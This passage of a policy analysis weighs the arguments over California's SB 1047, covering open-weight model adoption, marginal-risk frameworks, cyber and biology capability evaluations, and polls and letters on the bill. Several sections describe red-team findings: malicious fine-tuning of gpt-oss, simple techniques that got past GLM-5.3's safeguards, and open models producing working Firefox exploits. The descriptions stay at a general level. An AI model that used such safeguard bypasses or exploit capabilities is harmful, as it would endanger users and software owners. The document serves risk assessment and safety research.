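6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3×10^24 operations

This is about 3% of the bill's threshold. In June 2025, V3 and the related model R1 handled as much as three-quarters of the open-model traffic that Lambert and Brand could see on OpenRouter.

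Download counts exaggerate the importance of small models, because automated software downloads them repeatedly, while a company serving millions of customers may download a large model once. Developers also often train small models on the output of large ones, so people who use the small models benefit indirectly from the large ones. But a company worried about liability could have kept its largest model private and continued to release small ones. In the bill's first years, start-ups would have kept access to most of the open models they were using. The loss LeCun feared would have come later, as the best open models grew past the bill's threshold.

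By then, fewer start-ups would have depended on Meta. Longpre, Akiki and colleagues (2025), several of whom work at Hugging Face, analysed 2.2 billion downloads from the site in *Economies of Open Intelligence*. Google, Meta and OpenAI accounted for 40 to 60% of downloads before late 2022. Their share then fell sharply as downloads shifted to models from hobbyists, online communities and Chinese companies. Lambert and Brand found that Alibaba's Qwen models overtook Llama in September 2025 and had almost twice as many downloads by March 2026. On OpenRouter, Llama had 37.4% of the traffic among leading open models in January 2025. By August, no Llama model was in the monthly top ten, though some people may still have been using them.

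### American companies on Chinese models

On 20 November 2026 the Republican chairmen of the US House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House Select Committee on China published a seven-month investigation into three American companies that use Chinese open-weight models: Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor. The committees concluded that companies choose these models because they are cheap, easy to customise and nearly as good as the best, and that no American open-weight model matches them on price and performance. The Select Committee's *China is Trying to Get U.S. Companies Addicted to Chinese AI Models* (2026) presents the danger as a forced choice between expensive or proprietary American models and cheap Chinese ones.

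IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026) gives some of the figures that the companies reported to the investigators about their use of the models. Airbnb runs its own versions of Qwen on American servers, where Chinese models help with about 80,000 exchanges a day between the company and its guests and hosts. DoorDash had used 25 families of Chinese models, counting only those that cost at least $5,000 to run. It estimated that replacing one of them, which it had built into a larger system, could take six months. Neither company had paid a Chinese developer, so studies that track spending would miss much of this use. OpenRouter's data would also not include a model that Airbnb runs for itself.

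The chairmen wanted to warn the country about China and picked three companies already known to use Chinese models, so the investigation can't show how common the practice is. Airbnb and DoorDash are also large public companies, not start-ups. But the evidence of dependence comes from the companies themselves, and it supports LeCun's premise because even businesses that could easily afford closed models have built important systems on open ones.

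The market evidence gives less support to LeCun's conclusion that SB 1047 would have destroyed start-ups. If the bill had scared Meta into withholding its weights, start-ups could have turned to Qwen and DeepSeek, as many did without such a law. They would more likely have become dependent on China earlier than gone out of business. That is a serious objection to the bill, but a different one. Andreessen Horowitz came closer to making it in its August letter, which warned that Chinese companies were catching up quickly.

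The chairmen may also be too pessimistic about the American alternatives. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b had 37.8 million downloads by May 2026, according to Lambert and Brand. That was about six times as many as any other open model of its size.

### Universities

LeCun also predicted that, without open models, there would be no academic research on large models. Trišović, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *Science Is Falling Behind the Frontier*, studied scientific papers published up to 2024 and found that 78% of the models scientists adopted were open. This is limited support for his prediction, because most of those models analyse images rather than text. Nearly three-quarters of the models adopted in 2024 had under a billion weights, and SB 1047 would not have covered them.

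*Who Uses Open-Weight Models?* (Dunivin, 2026) provides a better test because it covers only language models, in about 157,000 papers published between January 2023 and June 2026. Papers that used a single family of models usually used it as a tool for studying something else, and in 2026, 44% of them used an open-weight family. Papers that used several families were more often research on the models themselves, and 87% of them included an open-weight family.

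LeCun's case for universities is stronger than his case for start-ups. A start-up can usually buy what it needs from OpenAI, but a researcher can't examine a model's weights, or retrain it to see what changes, when it runs on somebody else's server. Trišović and colleagues found that scientists customised open models in 40% of the cases where they adopted them, compared with 18% for closed models. Researchers could still have studied the smaller open models, so "no academic research" is an overstatement.

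Chinese developers have been replacing Meta here too. Dunivin found that among papers using a single model family, Llama's share fell from 12% in 2025 to 8.6% in 2026, while Qwen's reached 22%. This is partly because Chinese universities publish so much of this research. Researchers there had more than twice the odds of choosing an open-weight model, and Dunivin warns against reading the trend as a general turn towards open science.

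SB 1047 also offered universities a public computing cluster, CalCompute. *Open Science, Closed Models* (Trišović and Sivaloganathan, 2026) gives some reason to think this would have helped. It compared the funding behind 104,226 papers with the models the researchers used. Scientists who received hardware or supercomputer time were more likely to use open models and to modify them, while those with cloud credits from technology companies leaned towards closed ones. The paper presents these findings only as associations. Scientists who already plan to retrain an open model are more likely to ask for supercomputer time.

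But a cluster is of limited use without good models to run on it. Training Llama 3.1 405B again would cost around $38 million at Lee's price. CalCompute could have helped researchers study such a model, but it could hardly have replaced Meta as the supplier.

### Where the large AI companies stood

OpenAI and Google both opposed the bill, though they should have welcomed it if it was going to get rid of free competitors, since both make money from closed models and open ones undercut their prices. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, wrote to Wiener in August 2024 that the federal government, rather than individual states, should set rules for the most advanced AI. Meta also opposed the bill, which is hard to reconcile with LeCun's assurance that Meta would be fine. Andreessen Horowitz complained in its letter that the bill would help "big tech" and also that "nearly every major developer"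 had concerns about it, which is similarly hard to reconcile.

The changes Anthropic requested to SB 1047 suggest that it was not trying to burden its rivals, even though it is the best example for anyone who suspects regulatory capture. Anthropic sells closed models, and it first offered to support the bill if Wiener amended it, then told Newsom that the benefits likely outweighed the costs. But its requests, which included dropping the proposed new regulator and limiting penalties where no harm had occurred, made the bill lighter for everyone, including open-weight developers.

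The companies' opposition is good evidence that they did not shape the bill to suit themselves, but weaker evidence about what it would have done. The bill could still have strengthened large companies relative to smaller rivals. Google, for example, will prefer no rule to one that costs it a little, even if that rule would cost a smaller rival a lot.

### What open-weight developers would have done

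LeCun worked for Meta, a tech giant, and Andreessen Horowitz was protecting its investments, so the best source for the open-source community's own view is a letter that Mozilla, EleutherAI, and Hugging Face (2024) sent to Wiener on 8 August. Mozilla makes the Firefox browser, and EleutherAI is a non-profit research group that trains and releases its own models. The three organisations supported the bill's goals and praised CalCompute, but wrote that parts of the bill would "directly harm" the researchers, academics and small businesses who depend on open source.

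They objected most to the demand for "reasonable assurance" that a model and its derivatives would not cause critical harm. Like Howard, they compared a model to a word processor, whose maker can't give assurance that nobody will use it to write a ransom note. They also worried that start-ups and universities would soon reach the computing threshold, and that the new Frontier Model Division would have too much freedom to decide which models the law covered.

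Wiener addressed some of these objections in his August amendments. But he kept the requirement that developers test for what others might do with a model after release, so the letter's central complaint still applied, though less strongly.

The letter is much more measured than LeCun's posts. The three organisations asked for changes, did not predict the end of open-source AI, and named no developer that planned to hold back a model. None of them had trained a model near the threshold, so they knew what losing such models would be like but not whether Meta or Mistral would stop releasing them.

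Usage data also can't show whether SB 1047 would have discouraged developers from releasing open-weight models. Airbnb's reliance on Qwen shows what the company would lose without it, but not what Meta's lawyers would have advised under the bill. Settling the question would require evidence about the developers themselves, such as internal legal advice or their behaviour under a similar law.

Andreessen Horowitz offered one example of such behaviour. In the summer of 2024 Meta said it would not release its next Llama model, which could process images as well as text, in the European Union, and Apple said it might delay some AI features there. Both blamed European rules. But Apple objected to a competition law and Meta reportedly to privacy rules, so neither was reacting to a law on catastrophic harm. The episode does show that a large company will hold back an open model when it dislikes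 the legal risk, though Meta still released the model outside Europe.

Companies don't release weights for a quick profit, which makes their reaction to a bill like SB 1047 harder to predict. Jamison and Yu (2026), in *Competing for the Future of AI*, used Hugging Face data to estimate what developers gain and lose by being open. The short-term benefits covered less than half of the costs, so they concluded that developers must be counting on later gains. SB 1047 would have added to the costs. A company as rich as Meta, with a long-term plan that depends on open models, could have absorbed a fair amount of extra cost. A smaller company with just enough money to train one very large open model would have been much more likely to give up.

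## What technical studies show about the risks of open weights

LeCun's case against SB 1047 depended on the danger from released weights being small, not just on what company lawyers would have advised. A law that scared developers out of a few harmless releases could still be worth having if it prevented a disastrous one. He also held that openness makes AI safer because more people can find a model's faults and fix them. Neither point had much evidence behind it in 2024. Researchers have since tested both, mostly by measuring how well open models can hack into computers or help with biological weapons.

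### Marginal risk

Researchers usually judge an open-weight release by its marginal risk, which is the difference between two amounts:

marginal risk = expected harm if the developer releases the weights − expected harm if it doesn't

A criminal who can't download the new model can still get help from closed models, older open models, search engines and textbooks. If any of these would serve him equally well, the release adds little risk.

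Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues turned this idea into a procedure in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024). *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024) summarises it in six steps. The analyst specifies a threat, such as a gang attacking a hospital's computers, then works out how large that risk is without open models and what defences already exist. The analyst then gathers evidence of how much the release would add to the risk, assesses how hard the added risk would be to defend against, and states the assumptions and uncertainties. When Kapoor and colleagues applied the procedure to earlier work on cyberattacks, bioweapons and other misuse, they found too little research to say how large the marginal risk was. Some studies seemed to contradict each other only because they had covered different steps. LeCun and Hinton therefore had no good measurements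 to cite when they argued about the danger that year.

The result also depends heavily on what a model is compared with. If each new open model raises an amateur's chance of shutting down a power network by half a percentage point over the best earlier open model, no single release looks alarming, but twenty releases raise the chance by ten points. By comparing its model with existing open ones, a developer can learn whether its own release matters, but not whether releasing weights is safe in general. Comparisons with closed models can mislead because even a model that is much better at hacking doesn't help a criminal if the company blocks his requests.

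### The US government's review in 2024

In July 2024, during the fight over SB 1047, the US Commerce Department's National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) published a report on open weights, *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights*. NTIA considered restricting the release of weights, monitoring the risks and preparing to respond, or simply accepting openness. It chose monitoring, and recommended that the government not restrict open weights "at this time".

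This was good news for LeCun's side two months before the veto. But NTIA wrote that "quantifying the marginal risks and benefits is extremely difficult", according to Nextgov's *NTIA advocates open AI model weights in report to White House* (2024), and had not found the danger to be small. It also acknowledged that it could offer "relatively little insight" into future releases, the main subject of SB 1047. And it listed restrictions on access to models among the steps the government might take later, so it did not share LeCun's principle that the law should not regulate models.

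Waiting for evidence is reasonable only if somebody is collecting it, and NTIA admitted that the government could not yet monitor many of these risks or respond to them effectively. By 2026 another part of the Commerce Department, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), was testing leading open models, roughly as NTIA had asked.

### Developers' tests before release

Before OpenAI released its gpt-oss models in August 2025, it tried to make them as dangerous as it could. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) calls this "malicious fine-tuning". For biology, OpenAI trained the models on tasks related to creating biological threats, with access to a web browser. For hacking, it trained them on capture-the-flag challenges, in which the player breaks into a deliberately vulnerable system to find a hidden piece of text.

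The retrained gpt-oss still did worse than o3, a closed model that OpenAI rated below "High", the level at which it requires stronger safeguards. Gpt-oss might have enabled people to do slightly more in biology than other open models did. On most of the biology tests, another open-weight model already scored about as well, according to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025). These results contributed to OpenAI's decision to release the weights.

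The experiment partly answers one of the hardest objections to SB 1047, that a developer can't evaluate fine-tuned versions that don't exist yet. OpenAI fine-tuned such a version itself and evaluated it. But the test measured what one team could achieve with 2025 methods, and the weights will still be available to people who have better ones. OpenAI's own Safety Advisory Group reviewed the results, so the company was also judging its own work. And few developers have OpenAI's experience of training models, so a small one might get a reassuring result only because it was less skilled at making its model dangerous.

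In August 2026 the Chinese company Z.ai, also known as Zhipu, announced that it would hold back the weights of its new model, GLM-5.3, for two weeks because the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported that the company would use the time to test the model and strengthen its controls. Z.ai wrote in the model card, *GLM-5.3*, that this ability "developed faster than we expected" as training increased. After an evaluation with vetted security partners, Z.ai published the 320-billion-weight model under the MIT licence, one of the least restrictive in common use, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*.

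The delay did not produce strong safeguards. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues reported in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (September 2026) that simple techniques got past the model's safeguards in 64 to 100% of simulated tests. The same techniques failed against Anthropic's Claude models with their safeguards on. Fasano and colleagues published this for Anthropic, a competitor of Z.ai with a commercial reason to stress the difference. But the non-profit SaferAI also found that Z.ai's previous model, GLM-5.2, refused none of the offensive hacking or dual-use biology tasks it was given, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*.

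### Removing dangerous material from training data

Anyone who has a model's weights can cheaply remove the safeguards that its developer trained into it. A model that never learned the dangerous material might be harder to misuse, and *Deep Ignorance* (2025) tested this idea in biology. The researchers trained models of 6.9 billion weights from scratch, some on ordinary data and others on data filtered to remove text related to biological threats. The filtered models knew much less about that subject and did no worse on unrelated ones. They also resisted attempts to teach them the missing material, even with 300 million tokens of it, and withstood at least ten times as much of this training as models with earlier kinds of safeguards.

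That is the most encouraging technical result for open weights in this research, but the models were very small by 2026 standards, and they could still use dangerous information when someone supplied it, for example through a search tool. OpenAI gave gpt-oss a web browser in its biology test for much the same reason an attacker would.

Moonshot, another Chinese company, tried removing dangerous material from a far larger model. It released Kimi K3.1 Pro in October 2026 after taking security-related data out of two late stages of training. Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, describes the test that Moonshot used to measure the effect. The model got the source code of a program with a recently disclosed flaw, along with a short hint, and had three attempts to turn the flaw into a working attack. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, gives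 the scores, including one for a rival open model:

| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3, the previous version | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro as released | 81.0% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro trained without the removal | 90.5% |

The removal doubled the model's failures, from 9.5% of tasks to 19%, but undid only about a sixth of the improvement over Kimi K3. Hacking may be harder to filter out than biology because it draws on the same skills as ordinary programming, which Moonshot wanted to keep. Moonshot also started from Kimi K3's existing base model, whereas *Deep Ignorance* tested models whose data had been filtered before training began. Maier writes that nobody had deliberately trained the model to hack, which is hard to reconcile with his own report that Moonshot's training included security tasks.

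The added risk also depends on which model K3.1 Pro is compared with. It was far more dangerous than Kimi K3, but on this test it added no danger beyond DeepSeek's model, which anyone could already download. Without the removal, it would have added some. Moonshot said that it did not want open weights to extend the limits of AI hacking, and that K3.1 Pro still trailed closed models that had been public for at least three months. It was applying a marginal-risk rule to itself, though no law required it. Outsiders can examine the released weights, but they can't repeat the most important comparison because the test is Moonshot's own and the unfiltered version is private.

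### How far open models trail closed ones

If closed models gain a dangerous ability first, defenders have some time to prepare before criminals can download an open model that has it. Several groups have tried to measure that time. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested two Chinese open models on 70 short hacking tasks, with five attempts at each, and on longer attacks against simulated networks, then looked for closed models that had done equally well. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts the open models' lag at 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. In a separate test of one of the same models, CAISI found that it matched a closed model from four months earlier on hacking and one from six months earlier overall (*Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2*, 2026).

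The research group Epoch AI combines many tests into one index and lists several estimates of how far open-weight models trail closed ones on its *Open-weight models* page. One of these estimates, from Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, covers only hacking. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) compares models by how long a task would take a person. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, takes an open model's score on a general index and finds the first day a publicly available closed model had scored as high.

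| Source | Date of estimate | What it compares | Lag of the best open models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | October 2025 | General ability | About 3 months |
| Epoch AI | May 2026 | General ability | 4 months on average |
| AISI | July 2026 | Hacking | 4 to 7 months |
| Mozilla | September 2026 | Length of tasks | About 4.4 months |
| Barry | October 2026 | Hacking | 6 to 7 months |
| Raschka | December 2026 | General ability | 93 days |

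The estimates differ partly because they use different tests and partly because they count different closed models as an open model's equals. A discussion under *How far behind are open models*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, puts DeepSeek V4-Pro 5 months behind one group of closed models and 8 to 9 months behind another. The lag also depends on the date, because it grows by a day every day until a better open model appears. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when Moonshot published its weights on 4 November, and 93 days behind on 3 December. The best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

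When Meta released Llama 3.1 405B in July 2024, it was only 71 days behind the best public closed model, according to Raschka's figures. Open models were therefore about as close to the frontier during LeCun's campaign as they are now, but a model two or three months behind can do more now than it could then. This makes the lag a poor measure of danger on its own, though a power company can use it to estimate roughly how long it has to act on a warning. The best closed models may also be further ahead than any of these estimates suggest, since companies can use a model privately for months before releasing it.

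### Hacking tests on released models

AISI's hardest comparison used a simulated company network of about 20 machines, where a full attack takes 32 steps and would take a human expert around 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got about as far as a closed Claude model Anthropic had released less than seven months earlier. In later tests by AISI and CAISI, Moonshot's Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, while the most capable American models averaged 28.5. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attacks.

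The security firm Irregular found that GLM-5.3 completed 3 of 13 multi-stage attacks at least once, the best result the firm had recorded for an open model, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026). It failed the other ten, so it is not a reliable automatic hacker, but a criminal can attack many targets and needs only some of the attempts to work.

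Low prices make repeated attempts more practical. In AISI's tests, a long attack run cost about $85 with either of two closed Claude models, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. DeepSeek's model was clearly weaker on these attacks, but on shorter tasks that it and one of the Claude models both solved every time, it cost $0.28 a task, compared with $12.50 for the Claude model. An analysis of marginal risk that compares only the models' best performances would miss these price differences.

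The test closest to a real attack used the Firefox web browser. Mozilla publishes security fixes some time before users receive them, and *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) tested whether GLM-5.3 could work out the underlying flaws during that interval. The model produced working attacks on six recent Firefox releases, at a cost of roughly $1,000 each. An attacker could have stolen files and saved passwords from a user who opened a malicious page. No users were harmed in the experiment, but it is much more persuasive than a test on a laboratory network because Firefox is a real browser with 200 million users.

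### Whether openness makes AI safer

Almost everything in the last few pages is also evidence for LeCun's other claim. CAISI, Irregular, Epoch AI and one of Z.ai's competitors could all examine Z.ai's models because the weights were public. Closed models get outside scrutiny too, and AISI has tested several, but outsiders generally need the developer's permission to do more than a paying customer can.

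Some safety research requires access to a model's weights, including, according to AISI, part of the work of its own Model Transparency team. Before releasing gpt-oss, OpenAI was able to compare it with other open models in biology, which would have been much harder if those models had been private. Academic research on language models relies heavily on open ones, so without them researchers would know less about how to make any model safe.

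Outside scrutiny does less to fix a released model than LeCun suggests. When outsiders find a vulnerability in open-source software, the maintainers publish a fix, and most users have good reason to install it. But a criminal who has a dangerous version of GLM-5.3 has no reason to replace it with a safer one. Outside researchers can therefore do more to make the next model safer than to fix the current one.

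Defensive use is the other main benefit. According to SC Media's *Chinese AI model GLM-5.3 shows advanced bug-finding capabilities* (2026), Z.ai said it used GLM-5.3 to find 2,436 flaws in 269 software projects, some of them about 40 years old, and rated 1,097 of the flaws as medium to high severity. These are Z.ai's own figures, and they don't show how many of the flaws anyone has fixed. Moonshot argues that open models help people who maintain old code that security experts seldom review. This is plausible, since these maintainers rarely have large budgets.

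But defenders don't always need open weights. In 2026, Anthropic gave selected organisations access to its closed model Claude Mythos Preview, and they found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities before criminals had a comparable model. An open release can't give defenders this head start. However, Anthropic chooses who gets access, and a volunteer maintaining an obscure program may not be included.

The Firefox experiment further complicates the defensive case. Every flaw that a defender fixes in public gives attackers a clue they can use until users install the update. Finding more bugs produces more of these clues, so the benefit depends on how quickly software companies deliver their fixes. Mozilla could deliver fixes faster without any change to AI law, which fits LeCun's view that the answer is often to strengthen defences. A hospital that takes months to update its computers would stay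 exposed for longer.

Tom Uren, in contrast, thinks the argument over access is already out of date. In *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, Uren (2026) reads a warning from the cybersecurity agencies of five English-speaking countries as an admission that nobody can now restrict these abilities to well-meaning users. Even if he is right, a company that withholds a model well ahead of other models could still give defenders a few extra months.

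### LeCun's claims against the later evidence

The research supports LeCun's view of the open models that existed when he was campaigning. NTIA found too little evidence to justify restricting them, and when OpenAI deliberately tried to make gpt-oss dangerous a year later, the result could do little that other open models couldn't. But SB 1047 was mainly about later models, and LeCun's forecast about those looks much weaker now. The AI company employees whose view he called "distorted" in September 2024 had warned of cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. By October 2026, models that anyone could download were carrying out multi-stage attacks on simulated networks and breaking into a current web browser, even if they were still far from human-level intelligence.

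The evidence on biological weapons is much weaker. SaferAI found GLM-5.2 only a few months behind leading closed models on biology tasks, but these tests are done on a computer. A model that answers difficult questions about a virus may save an expert some time without enabling a novice to grow one, because the novice would still need equipment, materials and practice. LeCun's doubts remain more defensible here than on hacking.

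Even for hacking, nobody can convert these scores into a number of attacks or an amount of damage. AISI's simulated networks had no staff watching for intruders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so the tests may exaggerate what a model could do to a well-defended company. They may also understate what the open models can do, because AISI made no special effort to get the best performance from them. The tests don't measure how many criminals would use an open model, or how many of them would have managed the same attack without it, and marginal risk depends on both.

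Better data on the misuse of open models will be hard to get. Anthropic can search its records for customers who tried to use Claude for hacking, but Z.ai has no such records for downloaded copies of GLM-5.3, and victims may never learn which model, if any, an attacker used. A lack of confirmed disasters is therefore weaker evidence of safety for open models than for closed ones.

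## What surveys and open letters show about expert and public opinion

LeCun wrote that the "overwhelming majority of AI scientists" thought SB 1047 would solve nothing and would harm research. Unlike his forecasts about the bill, this claim could have been tested in 2024 by surveying AI scientists, but nobody seems to have done so. Both sides instead collected signatures and commissioned polls of voters.

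The claim is also stronger than it looks, because it is about scientists who held both opinions. If 60% thought the bill would solve nothing and 60% thought it would harm research, as few as 20% could have thought both.

### The rival letters

These were the main letters that AI researchers signed:

| Date in 2024 | Position | Who signed | What they wrote |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 August | For | Bengio, Hinton, Lessig and Russell | The risks are "probable and significant enough" to require safety testing |
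| By 9 August | Against | Researchers at the University of California, the University of Southern California and Stanford | The benefits are "questionable, unscientific, and hypothetical" |
| 9 September | For | More than 100 current and former employees of AI companies | Testing for severe harms is "feasible and appropriate" |
| Mid-September | Against | 228 names, including LeCun's | The bill would "stifle open-source AI development" |

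The University of California letter came closest to what LeCun said scientists thought. Faculty, postdocs and graduate students from seven of the university's campuses signed it, according to CalChamber (2024), the California Chamber of Commerce. The signatories from Stanford and Southern California were all postdocs and graduate students. The signatories doubted the bill's benefits and expected it to harm research by discouraging open releases, so they agreed with both halves of his claim. However, they wrote before the August amendments. The "virtually impossible" objection that Brookings quoted came from another letter against the bill, written by researchers at Caltech.

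On the other side, three of the four professors were AI scientists, and the fourth, Lessig, is a lawyer. The four called themselves "some of the experts who understand these systems most" and did not claim to speak for the field. A week later, in *California's AI safety bill will protect consumers*, Bengio (2024) wrote only that "many experts" agreed with him. Senator Wiener's office pointed out that Hinton and Bengio were the two most cited AI researchers of all time, but citations don't measure how many colleagues share a scientist's politics.

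Tech.co's *AI Workers Rebel Against Employers to Back Safety Bill* reported 113 signatories to the employees' letter, which LeCun dismissed as the work of people with a distorted view of AI. Thirty-seven of them worked at companies that opposed the bill: 19 at Google DeepMind, 15 at OpenAI and three at Meta. Axios' *Employees at top AI firms back California's AI bill* (2024) put the total at around 120 and listed the head of legal at Elon Musk's company xAI among the signatories, so not all were scientists.

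LeCun signed the petition *Please Veto Senate Bill 1047* as a professor at New York University. Some other distinguished researchers also signed, including Ion Stoica and Matei Zaharia of Berkeley and Surya Ganguli of Stanford. But only about 20 of the 228 entries list a university affiliation, and roughly another 20 list a job in AI research or engineering at a company. Most of the rest are founders, executives, investors and people from policy groups. Four people appear twice. Six people at one start-up, Kindo, including its head of marketing, account for nine entries. Three Meta employees besides LeCun signed, the same number as signed the letter supporting the bill.

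Organisations also took positions, as Mozilla, EleutherAI and Hugging Face had in August. The AI Alliance, which Meta and IBM launched, favoured a veto because it expected the bill to burden open-source development and limit start-ups' access to advanced models. The University of California, Berkeley is among the Alliance's founding members and collaborators, but this doesn't show what its scientists think, since Stoica and Zaharia opposed the bill and Russell supported it.

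### Why signatures cannot show a majority

An open letter shows how many people signed it, but not how many declined or never heard of it. Suppose there were 20,000 AI researchers, of whom 300 signed letters against the bill and 200 signed letters for it. The share of researchers opposed to the bill could be anything from 1.5% to 99%.

The smaller side of a debate may collect more signatures. If 5,000 researchers support a bill and 1% of them sign a letter, it gets 50 names, while a letter signed by 4% of 2,500 opponents gets 100. People are more likely to sign when they feel strongly, when a colleague asks them to, and when signing can't hurt their careers. A researcher whose work depends on free copies of Llama had a good reason to sign against SB 1047, while an OpenAI employee who supported the bill had a good reason to keep quiet.

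This also means that the letters in favour don't refute LeCun. After the veto, the bill's sponsors, the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Encode Justice and Economic Security California Action, counted over 70 academic researchers and more than 120 AI company employees on their side in *Governor Newsom Vetoes AI Safety Bill SB 1047, Disappointing Advocates* (2024). If 95% of 20,000 researchers had opposed the bill, 1,000 would still have supported it, about five times as many as the sponsors counted. The sponsors were also careless about majorities, listing "77% of California voters" as members of their coalition based on a poll that one of them had paid for.

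### What the pollsters asked voters

Pollsters avoid the worst problem with petitions by choosing whom to ask, but their results on SB 1047 depended heavily on the question. The 77% came from David Binder Research's *California Likely Voter Survey* (2024), which the Center for AI Safety's lobbying arm commissioned in May. Respondents read that companies would have to test their most powerful systems and "add reasonable safeguards" if the tests revealed a danger of catastrophe. This description outlined the bill fairly but gave respondents no reason to oppose it.

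The California Chamber of Commerce got the opposite result in August. Rosenblatt's polling firm told voters that the bill would create an agency "to determine how AI models can be developed" and would "require small startup companies to potentially pay tens of millions of dollars in fines" (Rosenblatt, 2024, *California Statewide Survey regarding AI*). Only 28% supported the bill and 46% opposed it. Just before this question, respondents had read that AI could create up to 11 million new jobs within five years in California, which had about 18 million jobs in total.

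Wiener said the Chamber's question described "a made-up bill no one is authoring", according to The American Prospect. He was largely right about the start-ups, since few small companies could spend more than $100 million training a model, or more than $10 million fine-tuning a covered one. He was less fair about the agency, because his bill still contained the Frontier Model Division when the interviews took place, from 9 to 12 August. He had removed it by the time the Chamber was promoting the poll at the end of the month.

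The Artificial Intelligence Policy Institute (AIPI), a think tank that favours regulation, gave respondents both sides' arguments in its *SB 1047 Survey* (2024). They read that opponents feared the bill would hit small and open-source developers hardest, and 59% supported it. But only 47% wanted their representatives to vote for it, and 38% weren't sure. Most had probably never heard of the bill before, so the 59% measures their first reaction to a paragraph about it. Support was 65% in AIPI's *Californians Support Strong Version of SB1047, Disagree With Anthropic’s Proposed Changes*, and 70% in a third poll in late August.

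Both camps worked on the best of the polls, AIPI's *2.5x More Voters Support SB1047 than Oppose it in Collaborative Poll*. The institute's director wrote the questions with Dean Ball, a critic of the bill who writes the newsletter Hyperdimensional. The description voters read included LeCun's main objection, that the bill could concentrate power in the AI industry by harming open-source AI, which opponents considered essential for competition and safety research. Even so, 62% supported the bill and 25% opposed it. This result is a good answer to the Chamber's poll, and Astral Codex Ten presents it as the supporters' reply.

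Economic Security Project Action's *New YouGov National Poll Shows 80% Support for SB 1047* (2024) reported support about as high as in the May poll, this time among voters nationwide. Most of the wording was the same as in the May poll.

| Poll in 2024 | Who was behind it | People asked | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| David Binder Research, May | A sponsor of the bill | 800 in California | 77% support |
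| AIPI, July | A group that favours regulation | 1,000 in California | 59% support, 20% oppose |
| Rosenblatt, August | Opponents of the bill | 1,005 in California | 28% support, 46% oppose |
| AIPI, September | AIPI and a critic of the bill | 1,018 in California | 62% support, 25% oppose |
| Economic Security Project Action, September | A sponsor of the bill | 1,136 nationwide | 80% want Newsom to sign |

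Support in the joint poll shrank as voters heard more. After reading further arguments from each side, 54% agreed more with the supporters and 28% with the opponents. When the pollsters named people and groups on each side, the split narrowed to 48% against 33%. The supporters' list included Hinton and Bengio, while AIPI's summary of the opponents' list includes Nancy Pelosi and unnamed academic organisations but not LeCun. In the question closest to the issue of open weights, more voters worried about criminals using AI (54%) than about power concentrating in big technology companies and closed models (31%).

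The Chamber's poll also found that voters preferred federal to state rules on AI by 51% to 25%, but "both" wasn't an option. When Congress considered a ten-year ban on state AI laws in 2025, a national poll included that option, and 73% of respondents chose both, according to Common Sense Media's *New Poll Reveals Strong Bipartisan Opposition to Proposed Ban*.

Later polls suggest that voters don't share LeCun's objection to rules for developers. GBH's *Most Mass voters support proposed AI regulations now up for debate* (2026) reported general support in Massachusetts for nine requirements, including reporting urgent safety problems within 24 hours and fines of up to $1 million per violation. Tech Oversight Project's *Obernolte and Trahan’s Constituents Oppose Their Efforts to Weaken AI Laws* (2026) covers the districts of two members of Congress whose bill would stop states from regulating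 model development. Wide majorities in both opposed weakening protections against catastrophic risks. The group that commissioned those polls was campaigning against the bill, so the polls' wording deserves the same suspicion as the Chamber's.

### Surveys of AI researchers

AIPI's *California Voters, Including Tech Workers, Strongly Support AI Regulation Bill SB1047* reports a July poll in which 64% of respondents who worked in the tech industry supported the bill and 17% opposed it. This is slightly better evidence of what AI scientists thought than the views of voters in general, but tech workers may also be web designers or salespeople. If a tenth of the 1,000 respondents worked in tech, the margin of error for that group would be about ten points either way.

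*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace et al., 2024) reports the largest survey of AI researchers from around that time, conducted in late 2023, before Wiener introduced SB 1047. The 2,778 respondents, about 15% of those contacted, had published at leading AI conferences or in leading journals. When asked in one question for the probability of future AI advances "causing human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", they gave a median answer of 5%. Between 38% and 51% of respondents, depending on the question's wording, put the chance at 10% or more. About 70% wanted society to give AI safety research higher priority.

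Researchers with strong feelings about AI risk may have been more likely to reply, but these answers still make it hard to call worry about catastrophe a fringe opinion in the field. They don't show support for SB 1047. A scientist could want much more safety research and still oppose the bill, as Joseph Gonzalez of Berkeley did when he wrote on the veto petition that the bill would kill the open models that safety research depends on.

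In 2019, Baobao Zhang and colleagues surveyed 524 machine-learning researchers, with a response rate of 17%, and published the results in *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2021). On openness, most respondents thought that research institutions should review work for possible harms before publishing it. This is the same basic idea as testing a model before releasing its weights, but the respondents were not endorsing a legal duty with penalties.

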